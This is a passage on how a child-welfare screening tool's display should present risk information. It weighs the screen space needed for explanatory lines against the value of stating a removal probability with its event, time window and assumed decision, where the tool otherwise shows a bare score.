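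Four lines may be too many, because Colorado screeners complained about too much information on the one Sibyl display that showed removal rates. Only the past-case figures change with the score, and people tend to stop reading text that never changes. An agency could move the last two lines into training or behind a button, at the risk that nobody reads them. If the screen has room for only one line, it could read "Removal within two years if investigated: 22 in 100". This is slightly longer than "Risk: 17 of 20" but gives the event, the time window, the assumed decision and the probability.
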